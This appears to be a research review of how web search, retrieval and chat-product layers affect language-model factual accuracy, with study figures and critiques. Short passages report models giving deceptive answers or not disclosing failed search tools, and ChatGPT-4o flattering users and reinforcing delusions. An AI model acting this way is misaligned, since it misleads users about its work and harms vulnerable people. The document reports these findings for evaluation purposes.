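GPT-4.1 did worse with the geocoder on all three measures. For o4-mini, the mean error fell and three more grants came within 10 km, but the median error rose. The study therefore gives no sign of a consistent benefit from the geocoder. It doesn't prove that the geocoder did harm either, because the sample is small and each model's confidence intervals for mean error with and without the geocoder overlap. The prompts also differed, since the one used with tools encouraged the models to search step by step.

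The grants name mills, plantations and parishes that no longer exist, but Google designed its geocoder for modern place names. An older program in the same study, which was not a language model, looked up "St. Paul's Parish", an Anglican parish in central Virginia, and got the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away. The language models could make similar mistakes and then compound them by averaging a wrong point with better ones. When the lookup found the right feature, it could work very well. On one grant, GPT-4.1 with the geocoder came within 1.5 km, while o3, the best single model without tools, was 9 km off.

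*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that web search had mixed effects on a different task, working out where a photograph was taken. On 500 images where the model had to choose between four countries, search lowered accuracy by 1.72% on average, and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. In one example, GPT-4o chose the right country without search, but with search it overlooked the types of tree and fence in the background and chose the wrong one. The researchers think these images contained too little detail to search for. On images with more clues, where the model had to name the location down to street level, search improved scores by about 6.5% in relative terms.

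A question that contains a place name gives the search tool a specific term to look up, so it is closer to the second task than to the first. But a search can still return the wrong page. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 a Wikipedia paragraph with each question, 17% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 10% changed from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases that improved, but in only 14% of those that got worse.

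Search tools may also struggle with rare places. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that retrieval systems that match text by meaning miss some subjects, and that rare ones are at particular risk. Kandpal and colleagues saw a mild version of this even with a simple keyword search. The villages a model is least likely to remember could therefore also be the hardest to find by searching.

### When to look a place up

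Retrieval is necessary when the place is obscure and the answer must be accurate to within a few kilometres. A better prompt can rule out the wrong country, and more reasoning can make better use of what the model has learned, but neither can supply digits it never learned. Retrieval is also necessary after a recent change, such as a new name or a moved town centre, and whenever the user needs a source for the number.

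For a capital city or a famous monument, a lookup is useful but not essential. The coordinates probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so the lookup mainly confirms them or adds decimals. A lookup is even less necessary for questions about which country or province a place is in. Mallen and colleagues got their best results by retrieving text only for less popular subjects and letting the model answer the rest from memory. This might work for places too, though popularity is an imperfect guide because a lesser-known place can share its name with a famous one, as Sydney in Nova Scotia does.

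Lookups are most likely to mislead when the name is old, when a better-known place shares it, or when the source lists a different point on a large feature. The user or the model can catch many of these errors by checking that the record has the right region and type of place, and that the name fits the period. They can also compare the lookup with the closed-book answer, which may be off by 10 or 20 km. If the two are 400 km apart, one of them is probably for the wrong place.

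## How much does web search change accuracy when everything else stays fixed?

Researchers who switched web search on and off for one model, through one API, usually found that search made it much more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gained about 33 percentage points on questions about older facts, and several leading models gained 31 to 46 points on questions about the day's news. But the gain depends on the search tool as well as the model. In one test, two search tools made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was without search.

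### Older facts

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; revised August 2026) is the most detailed test on short factual questions. Kale sent 783 questions to each of four models twice, once without a search tool and once with a tool the model could use up to twice. The prompt didn't tell the model to search. The questions covered facts from before the models' training cut-offs, such as who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched one of the accepted wordings.

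| Model | Search off | Search on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 32.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 33.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 13.7 points |

Kale chose these questions because a model could in principle answer them from its weights. The two smaller models still got about half or more of them wrong, which fits the evidence that models are poor at reproducing rare facts, even ones that were in their training text.

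By these figures, search removed between 51% and 68% of each model's errors. The larger models gained fewer points mainly because they had fewer errors to remove. Searching added about one cent to the cost of each question.

### Which answers changed

A gain of 33 points could mean that search corrected a third of the answers and made none wrong, or that it corrected many more but also turned a lot of right answers wrong. To find out which, Kale compared each model's answers with and without search, counting only the questions on which the model chose to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 questions.

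| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without search** | 210 | 33 |
| **Wrong without search** | 295 | 143 |

Search corrected 67% of the answers that had been wrong without it and made 14% of the right ones wrong, or about nine corrections for each new error. The bigger problem was the 143 questions that Claude got wrong both with and without search.

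These counts agree with the headline result. If the answers to the other 102 questions were equally accurate in both conditions, the gain should be:

(295 − 33) ÷ 783 ≈ 33.5 points

The headline gain is 33.3 points. (The paper's first version, from November 2025, had the labels on the two smaller models' tables the other way round, so it gave Claude 246 corrected and 26 spoiled answers among 607 searched questions. In the revised version those are GPT-5-mini's counts.)

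The tables have only one answer per question in each condition, so some of the 33 answers that went from right to wrong with search, and some of the 295 that went from wrong to right, might have changed without it too. A second closed-book run would have shown how often answers change without search.

The other three tables don't fit the headline figures. GPT-5-mini searched on 607 questions and got 464 of them right. Even if it got all 176 of the others right, its accuracy with search would be:

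(464 + 176) ÷ 783 ≈ 81.7%

The headline figure is 84.6%. The larger models' tables have the same problem, and it makes a big difference to their gains.

| Model | Gain from headline accuracy | Gain from changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.3 points | 33.5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.3 points | 28.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.2 points | 36.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.7 points | 29.9 points |

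The paper gives no way to tell which set of figures is wrong. It also contradicts itself on how the larger models use search. It reports in one passage that they benefit more from corrections than the smaller models do, and in another that they use search more to verify answers they already had right. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is therefore the most reliable. Both calculations give a gain of around 30 points for GPT-5-mini, but the gain for the two larger models could be about 15 points or more than twice that.

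### Confidence after a search

Kale also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and measured how well it matched their accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A model that is right 80% of the time when it states 0.8, and so on at every level, scores zero.

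| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

With search, all four models became more accurate but less well calibrated. Kale's explanation is that models become overconfident when they can search, stating high confidence whether or not the search found the answer.

This is plausible but can't fully account for the figures. If GPT-5-mini had stated a confidence of 1 for every answer, its accuracy of 84.6% would give a calibration error of 0.154, well below 0.27. To reach 0.27, it would also have to be underconfident about many right answers. The other three models' calibration errors are also higher than overconfidence alone could produce, though Claude Haiku's is only slightly higher.

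The Brier scores look even stranger. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and a model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25. With search, the four models did worse than that, scoring between 0.29 and 0.41, even though they got 75–91% of the answers right. The calibration figures may cover a different set of answers from the accuracy figures, or some of the figures may be wrong.

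The direction of the change may still be right. If so, a developer who wants to use a model's confidence to decide when to search should ask for that confidence before giving the model a search tool. Kale also recommends checking other signals, such as whether the sources agree.

### Recent facts

Kale's other 288 questions had answers that changed after the models' training cut-offs, such as who leads a company. With search available, GPT-5-mini answered 68.4% correctly, Claude Haiku 4.5 60.8%, GPT-5 71.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.2%. There was no run with search off, so these scores don't directly measure how much search improved accuracy. But whenever a model answered without searching, its answer was wrong.

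In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models with and without web search. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories and sent them to the models through their APIs. On the questions about the US and Canada, the models scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without. Grok 4's score fell the most without search, from about 97% to 51%, and GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 points.

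The multiple-choice format helps explain how models could answer more than half of these questions about events after their training. With five options, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and a model that knows the background to a story can often do better. Without the options, closed-book scores would probably be lower. So would scores with search, which fell by 16–17 points when Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day check.

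*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five models on 200 multiple-choice questions written from news stories of November 2025, with "not enough information" as an option. Only GPT-5 mini had the same prompt and procedure with and without web search.

| GPT-5 mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 36.5% | 14% | 49.5% |
| Search on | 82.5% | 3.5% | 14% |

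Search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 46 points, but only about a quarter of that gain came from fewer wrong answers. The rest came from fewer declined questions. Without search, the model already declined many questions it couldn't answer correctly, so search made it much more useful but only somewhat less misleading. For a model that guesses instead of declining, the same 46-point gain could include a much larger drop in wrong answers.

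On 200 general-knowledge questions in the same study, the models scored at least 98.5% without search, so search could barely improve their scores. GPT-5 mini searched on only two of the questions. The average gain from search on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions the model can already answer.

In a live test, the search results can differ from one model to the next. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) avoided this by giving every model the same ten saved results for each question. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and several open models on facts that had changed since their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When the models were asked whether a claim was accurate, search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 points. This is close to the gains in the live tests, although the saved results were deliberately chosen to always include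 a page with the correct answer.

### Longer answers

Search also reduces errors in longer answers. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), compares several models with browsing on and off. OpenAI trained the models to be accurate in both conditions because many API requests don't use browsing.

The tests used prompts from two public collections. FActScore has prompts for biographies of notable people, and LongFact has prompts for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them against the web in batches of ten. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's two charts, one with browsing off and one with browsing on.

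| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | Off | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | On | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Browsing helped most on biographies, where it cut the share of wrong claims by about three quarters for both gpt-5-thinking and o3. It helped much less on broad concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing. Biographies probably benefit more because they need many dates, places and job titles that a model must either remember or look up.

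On biographies, o4-mini made far more errors than o3 without browsing but slightly fewer with it. How models rank without search may therefore be a poor guide to which will be more accurate with search.

These figures aren't comparable with the accuracy scores for factual lookups. A model can lower its share of wrong claims by making only safe claims, and the charts don't show whether browsing made the answers shorter or more cautious. The grader also searched the web, so it could have accepted a false claim if it found the same mistaken page as the model. For short questions, the system card gives results only without web access. In that setting, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly.

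OpenAI's newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, in its section on hallucinations, that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The report doesn't compare results on the same test with browsing on and off, so it doesn't show how much browsing helps GPT-6 Astra.

### The search tool matters

The same model can gain or lose accuracy depending on which search tool it uses. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 without search and with three search tools.

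| GPT-5.4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search | 48.6% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% |
| Tavily | 41.0% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy rose 21.5 points with OpenAI's own search tool and fell 12.5 points with DuckDuckGo. An evaluator who tested only one of these tools could conclude that search helps GPT-5.4 a lot or that it hurts, depending on the tool. The open model Qwen3.8-27B improved with all three search tools, and its scores ranged only from 31.9% to 42.4%. GPT-5.4 may work best with OpenAI's tool because the company developed the two together, but the results don't test this explanation.

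Kale also found a large difference between search systems. For the 288 questions about recent changes, a simple program searched Google every time, took the titles and snippets of the top two results, and had the model summarise them before answering. The four models then scored 85–91%, compared with 61–71% with their makers' search tools. Searching every time accounts for only part of this improvement of 19 to 25 points, because the models skipped the search on just 6–12.5% of the questions when searching was optional.

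Some models also make better use of the same tool than others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of everyday knowledge in several languages, gave two small open models a DuckDuckGo tool for French trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3.5-9B without search (51% to 47%), but Qwen scored much higher with it (79% to 63%). The study suggests that Qwen, the newer model, may be better at writing search queries.

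Search seems to help less when no single page is likely to contain the answer. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated numbers from datasets on topics such as health and personality. With search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2's error roughly halved, though that change wasn't statistically significant. *WildSEEK* (2026), which compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models on factual and analytical questions, found that search didn't meaningfully improve factuality. The large gains on factual lookups may therefore not extend to every kind of question.

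### Where searches go wrong

A search-enabled model can fail by not searching, writing a poor query, getting a page that is close but wrong, or misreading a good page. Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors in their six-language news test into eight types, using a majority vote of three language models.

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant material, or too little | 38.8% |
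| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the information but gave a badly formatted answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped an important qualifier | 1.5% |

The first two types make up 71.5% of the errors, so finding the right source was a much bigger problem than understanding it. The exact shares are less certain, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The first type also combines several causes, including poor queries and failed searches.

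### Not searching

GPT-5-mini didn't search on 36 of Kale's 288 questions about recent changes, and it got all 36 wrong. It gave about 91 wrong answers in total, so roughly 40% of its errors came from not searching. For GPT-5, the share was about 28%.

Mistral Small, one of the models Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested, had a more extreme version of this problem. It searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, but got 38 of those 39 right. On most of the others it answered "not enough information", even though it could probably have found the answer by searching. Its accuracy was 42% with search, barely above the 39% without. The prompt may have contributed, since it limited the model's searches to current information and obscure facts outside its knowledge.

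Wording also affects whether a model searches. GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time when a question included a year or a word such as "latest", and 82% of the time when it didn't. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34% and 2%. This could be a problem for questions about places, because someone asking for a village's coordinates has no reason to mention a date.

The search tool may also fail when a model tries to use it. In OpenAI's tests with broken browsing tools, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. In a later OpenAI test, the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers failed to disclose this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. A user who sees only the answer might not know that the search failed.

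### Poor queries and the wrong page

One of Kale's models had to say who headed the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. Two people reviewed a sample of failed searches. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they blamed the query in 58% of the failures on older facts, the source in 28%, and the model's use of the source in 15%. For failures on recent changes, they blamed the source in 48% and the query in 39%.

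The equivalent shares for the larger models are less reliable. Kale reports a sample of 150 failed searches on older facts for each model, but GPT-5's headline accuracy implies only about 73 wrong answers of any kind.

A second search often failed to produce a correct answer. On older facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78% of the time after one search and 35% after two. Kale takes such declines as a sign that unnecessary searches can reduce accuracy. But models probably search again when a question is hard or the first search has failed, so accuracy would be lower after two searches even if the second one did no harm.

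Even a good query can lead to the wrong page. When asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model searched for "Mozambique president in 1996" but cited a 1975 article about Samora Machel, the country's first president. The correct answer was Joaquim Chissano.

Such pages are harder to spot when they are about the right subject. Suzgun and colleagues cite a Hindi news story in which Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A model instead used a figure from English sources, which gave 10–12%. Its answer was wrong according to the answer key, but may have been accurate for a different period or definition. Some of the 32.7% of errors in this category may therefore reflect disagreement between sources more than a mistake by the model.

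Problems like this were especially common in Hindi. The models averaged 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear. Turning search off also made less difference in Hindi, where GPT-5 dropped only 15 points, partly because search was already less effective there.

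### Misusing a good page

Models sometimes find the right page and still give the wrong answer. In one of Kale's examples, a model found a list of Olympic host cities but named Tokyo as the most recent summer host instead of Paris.

Search tools usually return a short snippet from each page, and Walters and colleagues found that models often answered from these snippets without opening the pages. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, opened no pages and confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's own website. The claim was false because Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

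Across the models in a test with saved results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. Models may have read more carefully on some kinds of question than on others, so this doesn't prove that opening the page caused the difference. A second test gives stronger evidence. The open model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the researchers put the same page in the prompt.

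The page didn't help every model as much. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims, down from 16 without the page. To see why, Walters and colleagues gave three models prompts that named a footballer's old club as the current one. Some of the prompts also included a page naming the new club. They then looked at how strongly the models favoured each club at each stage of their internal calculations. When qwen3-8b failed, it favoured the new club for a while but switched to the old one in the final layers. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to stop it choosing the old club, which the prompt had asserted and the model may also have remembered from training.

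Repeating the question can help a searching model. The model reads the question before the web pages, so the question may be far back in the text by the time it answers. In one type of task, models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. When the full prompt was repeated after each page they opened, they corrected 41 of the 157 answers they had previously got wrong.

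## What besides web search separates a chat product from its API?

A chat product adds hidden instructions, filters and personal settings to a model, and it may run a different checkpoint from the API. These differences can change accuracy even without web search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven chatbots and to the matching API models, with search switched off where possible. The API models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Since search usually makes a model more accurate on factual lookups, these other differences may hide part of its benefit. Comparing a chatbot that searches with an API model that doesn't therefore measures both effects together.

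### Instructions, settings and personal data

Chat products usually put a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company, before the user's question. An API request has one only if the developer writes it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on multiple-choice questions about safety, without search. Through the API, 39.1% of the answers contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% in ChatGPT, where the rest added some explanation. ChatGPT's system prompt probably explains this difference.

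Instructions affect how often a model declines to answer, so a system prompt can also change whether it guesses a village's longitude or says it doesn't know.

Reasoning effort is how much a model works through a question before it answers. Developers can set it in the API, while a chat product chooses a default or ties it to a menu option such as "Fast" or "Thinking". It can change scores a lot on some tests. In Wang and colleagues' API tests on HellaSwag, which involves picking the most plausible continuation of a scene, GPT-5.4 scored 86–87% with reasoning off and 92–94% with it on. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from about 92% to 88% with reasoning on. The effect is probably smaller on the obscure facts discussed earlier.

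A chatbot may also personalise its responses using a person's custom instructions, earlier chats and saved memories, which a plain API call lacks. Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo found in 2025 that the same prompt could get different responses from an API call and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions.

A chat product's text box can change the form of a prompt. One of the chatbots Wang and colleagues used turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so they had their software enter the text without pasting it.

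### Which checkpoint answers?

The name in a chatbot's menu doesn't identify an exact checkpoint, and companies generally don't disclose which one produced a given answer. OpenAI offers API models, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, that it describes as the ones ChatGPT uses, but they may still behave differently through the API than in ChatGPT.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat product, using long conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o flattered the user, reinforced delusions and showed other harmful behaviour nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat product. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. When the team retested one API model under the same name two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.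 These conversations are very different from factual lookups, but the results show that a model's name can be a poor guide to what the company is running.

A company can also route requests to different versions of a model depending on the account, the subscription or an experiment the user doesn't know about. Wang and colleagues looked for this by running 200 questions from three accounts at each company. The three Gemini accounts scored between 91.2% and 91.8%. The ChatGPT accounts scored between 90.7% and 93.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results give no clear evidence of routing by account, though they can't rule out other kinds of routing.

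### When a fallback model answers

A chat product can return an answer from a different model than the one the user selected. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry in the Claude app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

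Through the API, the same request produced a refusal. Developers could have Opus 4.8 answer instead, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that they had to ask for this in every request. The response then names the model that answered, which may not be the one requested. Once a conversation has fallen back, later questions can go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker in the answer itself, so the guide recommends checking the usage record.

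Suppose an evaluator had asked Fable 5 at launch which toxin a certain snail produces. The app might have returned an answer from Opus 4.8, while the API returned no answer. The evaluator could then have concluded that Fable 5 knew the fact in the app but not through the API, although Fable 5 hadn't answered in either.

How these cases are scored can change a result substantially. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback answers included and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. On the firm's overall index, which covers many other subjects, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the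 tasks in its own index triggered the fallback, and it included those answers in its published score for Fable 5.

Web search can itself trigger a switch between models. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A harmless question about where a laboratory is could bring up a page about the lab's work on viruses and send the conversation to another model. Anthropic doesn't report how often search results cause this. An evaluator who turns search on without checking which model answered could mistake a change of model for an effect of search.

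The classifiers also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, and that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By then the fallback for biology was Opus 5, a newer model. A biology test of "Claude Fable 5" could therefore have measured mostly Opus 4.8 in June and mostly Fable 5 in late August.

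Newer models work similarly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology in most Claude apps, while API customers still have to set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic says some requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also fall back to a less capable model.

An evaluator can't assume that a product will disclose every change to its answers. Anthropic at first didn't tell users that it was limiting how well Fable 5 answered requests about developing advanced language models, though few people would ask a factual lookup on that subject. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the company apologised after an outcry and made these interventions visible.

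### Seven chatbots with search switched off

The audit by Wang and colleagues at Stanford is the broadest test of what these layers do together. It covered GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models, and the Fast and Thinking modes of Gemini 3 Flash. The team matched each with the closest API model it could find in the companies' documentation.

Six of the nine benchmarks were standard tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense, which the team shortened to 858 questions. The others were BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, AITA, which tests whether a model sides with whoever is asking, and AA-Omniscience, the closed-book factual test from Artificial Analysis. Between March and May 2026, the team sent every question five times to the chatbot and five times to the API, within seconds of each other. It disabled personalisation and used fresh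 browser profiles.

The researchers turned off all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't turn off search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with "Please do not use web search." They conclude that tools can't have contributed to the gap, but this is too strong for Gemini, which may have searched anyway. Those searches would probably have raised the chatbot's score on factual questions, though, and so narrowed the gap.

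All seven systems scored lower as chatbots than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The average gap was 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap varied a lot from test to test, and on some tests the chatbot did better. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored 2.5 points higher on BBQ in ChatGPT than through the API.

AITA, which measures flattery rather than accuracy, had a gap of 11.9 points, far larger than on any other benchmark. The simple average of the nine gaps is 3.5 points, but it falls to 2.4 without AITA.

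The chatbots were also less consistent. Two API runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for two chatbot runs.

The paper compares the loss of accuracy to "downgrading a full model version", which is a little misleading. In its tests, the average absolute difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning off was 4.5 points. But the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back to the older one would usually have raised the score. The comparison still shows that changing the access route can change a score about as much as changing the version.

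### The gap on factual questions

AA-Omniscience is the benchmark closest to factual lookup. The middle column shows the API models' scores when the team added a publicly circulated version of the chatbot's system prompt. The team had no such prompt for two of the systems.

| System | API | API with system prompt | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 63.2% | – | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 63.1% | 55.5% | 53.3% |
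| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 58.0% | 53.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 58.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 50.4% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.1% | – | 11.6% |

Every chatbot scored lower than its API model, by 3.9 points on average. If the same was true of GPT-4o in 2025, the other layers would have lowered ChatGPT's score in the herbarium experiment, and search would have had to offset that loss as well as produce ChatGPT's lead. This is only a possibility, because the herbarium experiment used a different model and a different task.

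Lower scores also don't show that the chatbots knew fewer facts. The researchers left declined questions out of the calculation, so a model can lose accuracy just by guessing more. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and declines another 100. It scores 50%. If a system prompt then leads it to guess at 20 of the questions it had declined, and every guess is wrong, its score drops:

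50 ÷ (50 + 70) ≈ 42%

The model knows exactly as much as before.

Gemini's Fast and Thinking modes show how hard it is to identify why an app and its API score differently. To match the two modes in the API, the team ran one model at low and high reasoning effort, and the scores were almost identical. In the app, Fast scored 8.2 points lower than Thinking, so reasoning effort alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The system prompt is a more likely explanation, because adding it lowered Fast's API score to within 2.2 points of its app score.

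### Can developers reproduce the chatbot's settings?

Across the five systems with a circulated system prompt, adding the prompt to the API requests hardly changed the accuracy gap, which suggests that system prompts don't explain the gap in general. Wang and colleagues report that its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Those figures don't match the gaps in their own results table, which average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but the table doesn't show the gap closing either. The prompts did make the API models about as inconsistent as the chatbots.

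The prompts changed individual scores, but not always towards the chatbot's. On AA-Omniscience, both larger Claude models scored higher with the prompt, although the chatbots had scored lower. On HellaSwag, the prompt cut GPT 5.3 Instant's score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while ChatGPT itself scored 91.3%. Either the circulated text differed from the prompt ChatGPT was using, or another layer cancelled its effect. The researchers acknowledge that the texts may be incomplete or out of date. Developers therefore can't rely on these prompts to imitate a chatbot, but the real prompts could still cause much of the gap.

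The team also varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next fragment of text. It tested four API models on BBQ and HellaSwag and found no significant change in accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference, of 2.2 points, in only one of eight tests. This evidence is limited because the gap for these models on those two benchmarks was only 2.4 points. The team didn't vary the settings on AA-Omniscience, or on the tests with the largest gaps.

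Earlier questions left in the conversation could also affect the scores. The paper's methods section describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes a single session for all 200 BBQ questions. This probably matters little. When the researchers repeated the test with a new chat for each question, ChatGPT scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%.

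The remaining layers are hidden from anyone outside the companies. They include the exact checkpoint, hidden routing and any processing of the answer before it reaches the screen. Wang and colleagues call the uncertainty about checkpoints a central limitation. Part of the apparent effect of the chat product could come from a difference between two models.

### Do the rankings hold?

Someone choosing a model may care less about its exact score than about whether it beats the alternatives. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by their API scores and again by their chatbot scores. The rank correlation between the two orders averaged only 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

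The match was poor where the systems had similar scores. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the API scores all fell between 93.0% and 96.4%, so a gap of two points could move a system several places. The rank correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience it was 0.96, because the scores ranged from about 12% to 63% and most of the gaps were too small to change the order. Only one pair switched places: Gemini 3 Flash Fast was ahead of GPT 5.4 Thinking through the API but behind it as a chatbot. Each of the two moved by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2:

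1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (7 × (7² − 1)) ≈ 0.96

API results may therefore be a good guide to which chatbot knows more facts when the differences are large, but a lead of a few points is less reliable. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the app. The rankings could change again with search turned on, since none of these tests deliberately included it.

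### ChatGPT and the API, each with and without search

Encarnación and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the API, each with and without web search. They used ChatGPT without logging in, which avoided most personalisation, and the API model that OpenAI offers as its equivalent. Within one week, they asked 401 questions three times in each of the four set-ups, which gave 4,812 responses.

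These were not factual lookups. The 198 BBQ questions are about people in short scenes. In one, a man and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using it. The right answer is that the scene doesn't provide enough information. The 203 SafetyBench questions require judgements about safety, such as whether a paragraph is discriminatory.

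| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| **SafetyBench, API** | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| **SafetyBench, ChatGPT** | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| **BBQ, API** | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| **BBQ, ChatGPT** | 79.1% | 75.9% |

Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, although it raised accuracy in most tests on factual lookups. It had little to offer on questions such as which of two invented people disliked using a phone, because no web page could contain the answer. It may also have distracted the model from the scene, for instance by turning up articles about older people and technology.

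With search off, the API scored higher than ChatGPT by 2.8 points on BBQ and 2.6 on SafetyBench. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on BBQ and found ChatGPT 2.5 points ahead. They used paid accounts and a different sample of questions, so the direction of a small gap may depend on the details of the test, even for one model and one benchmark.

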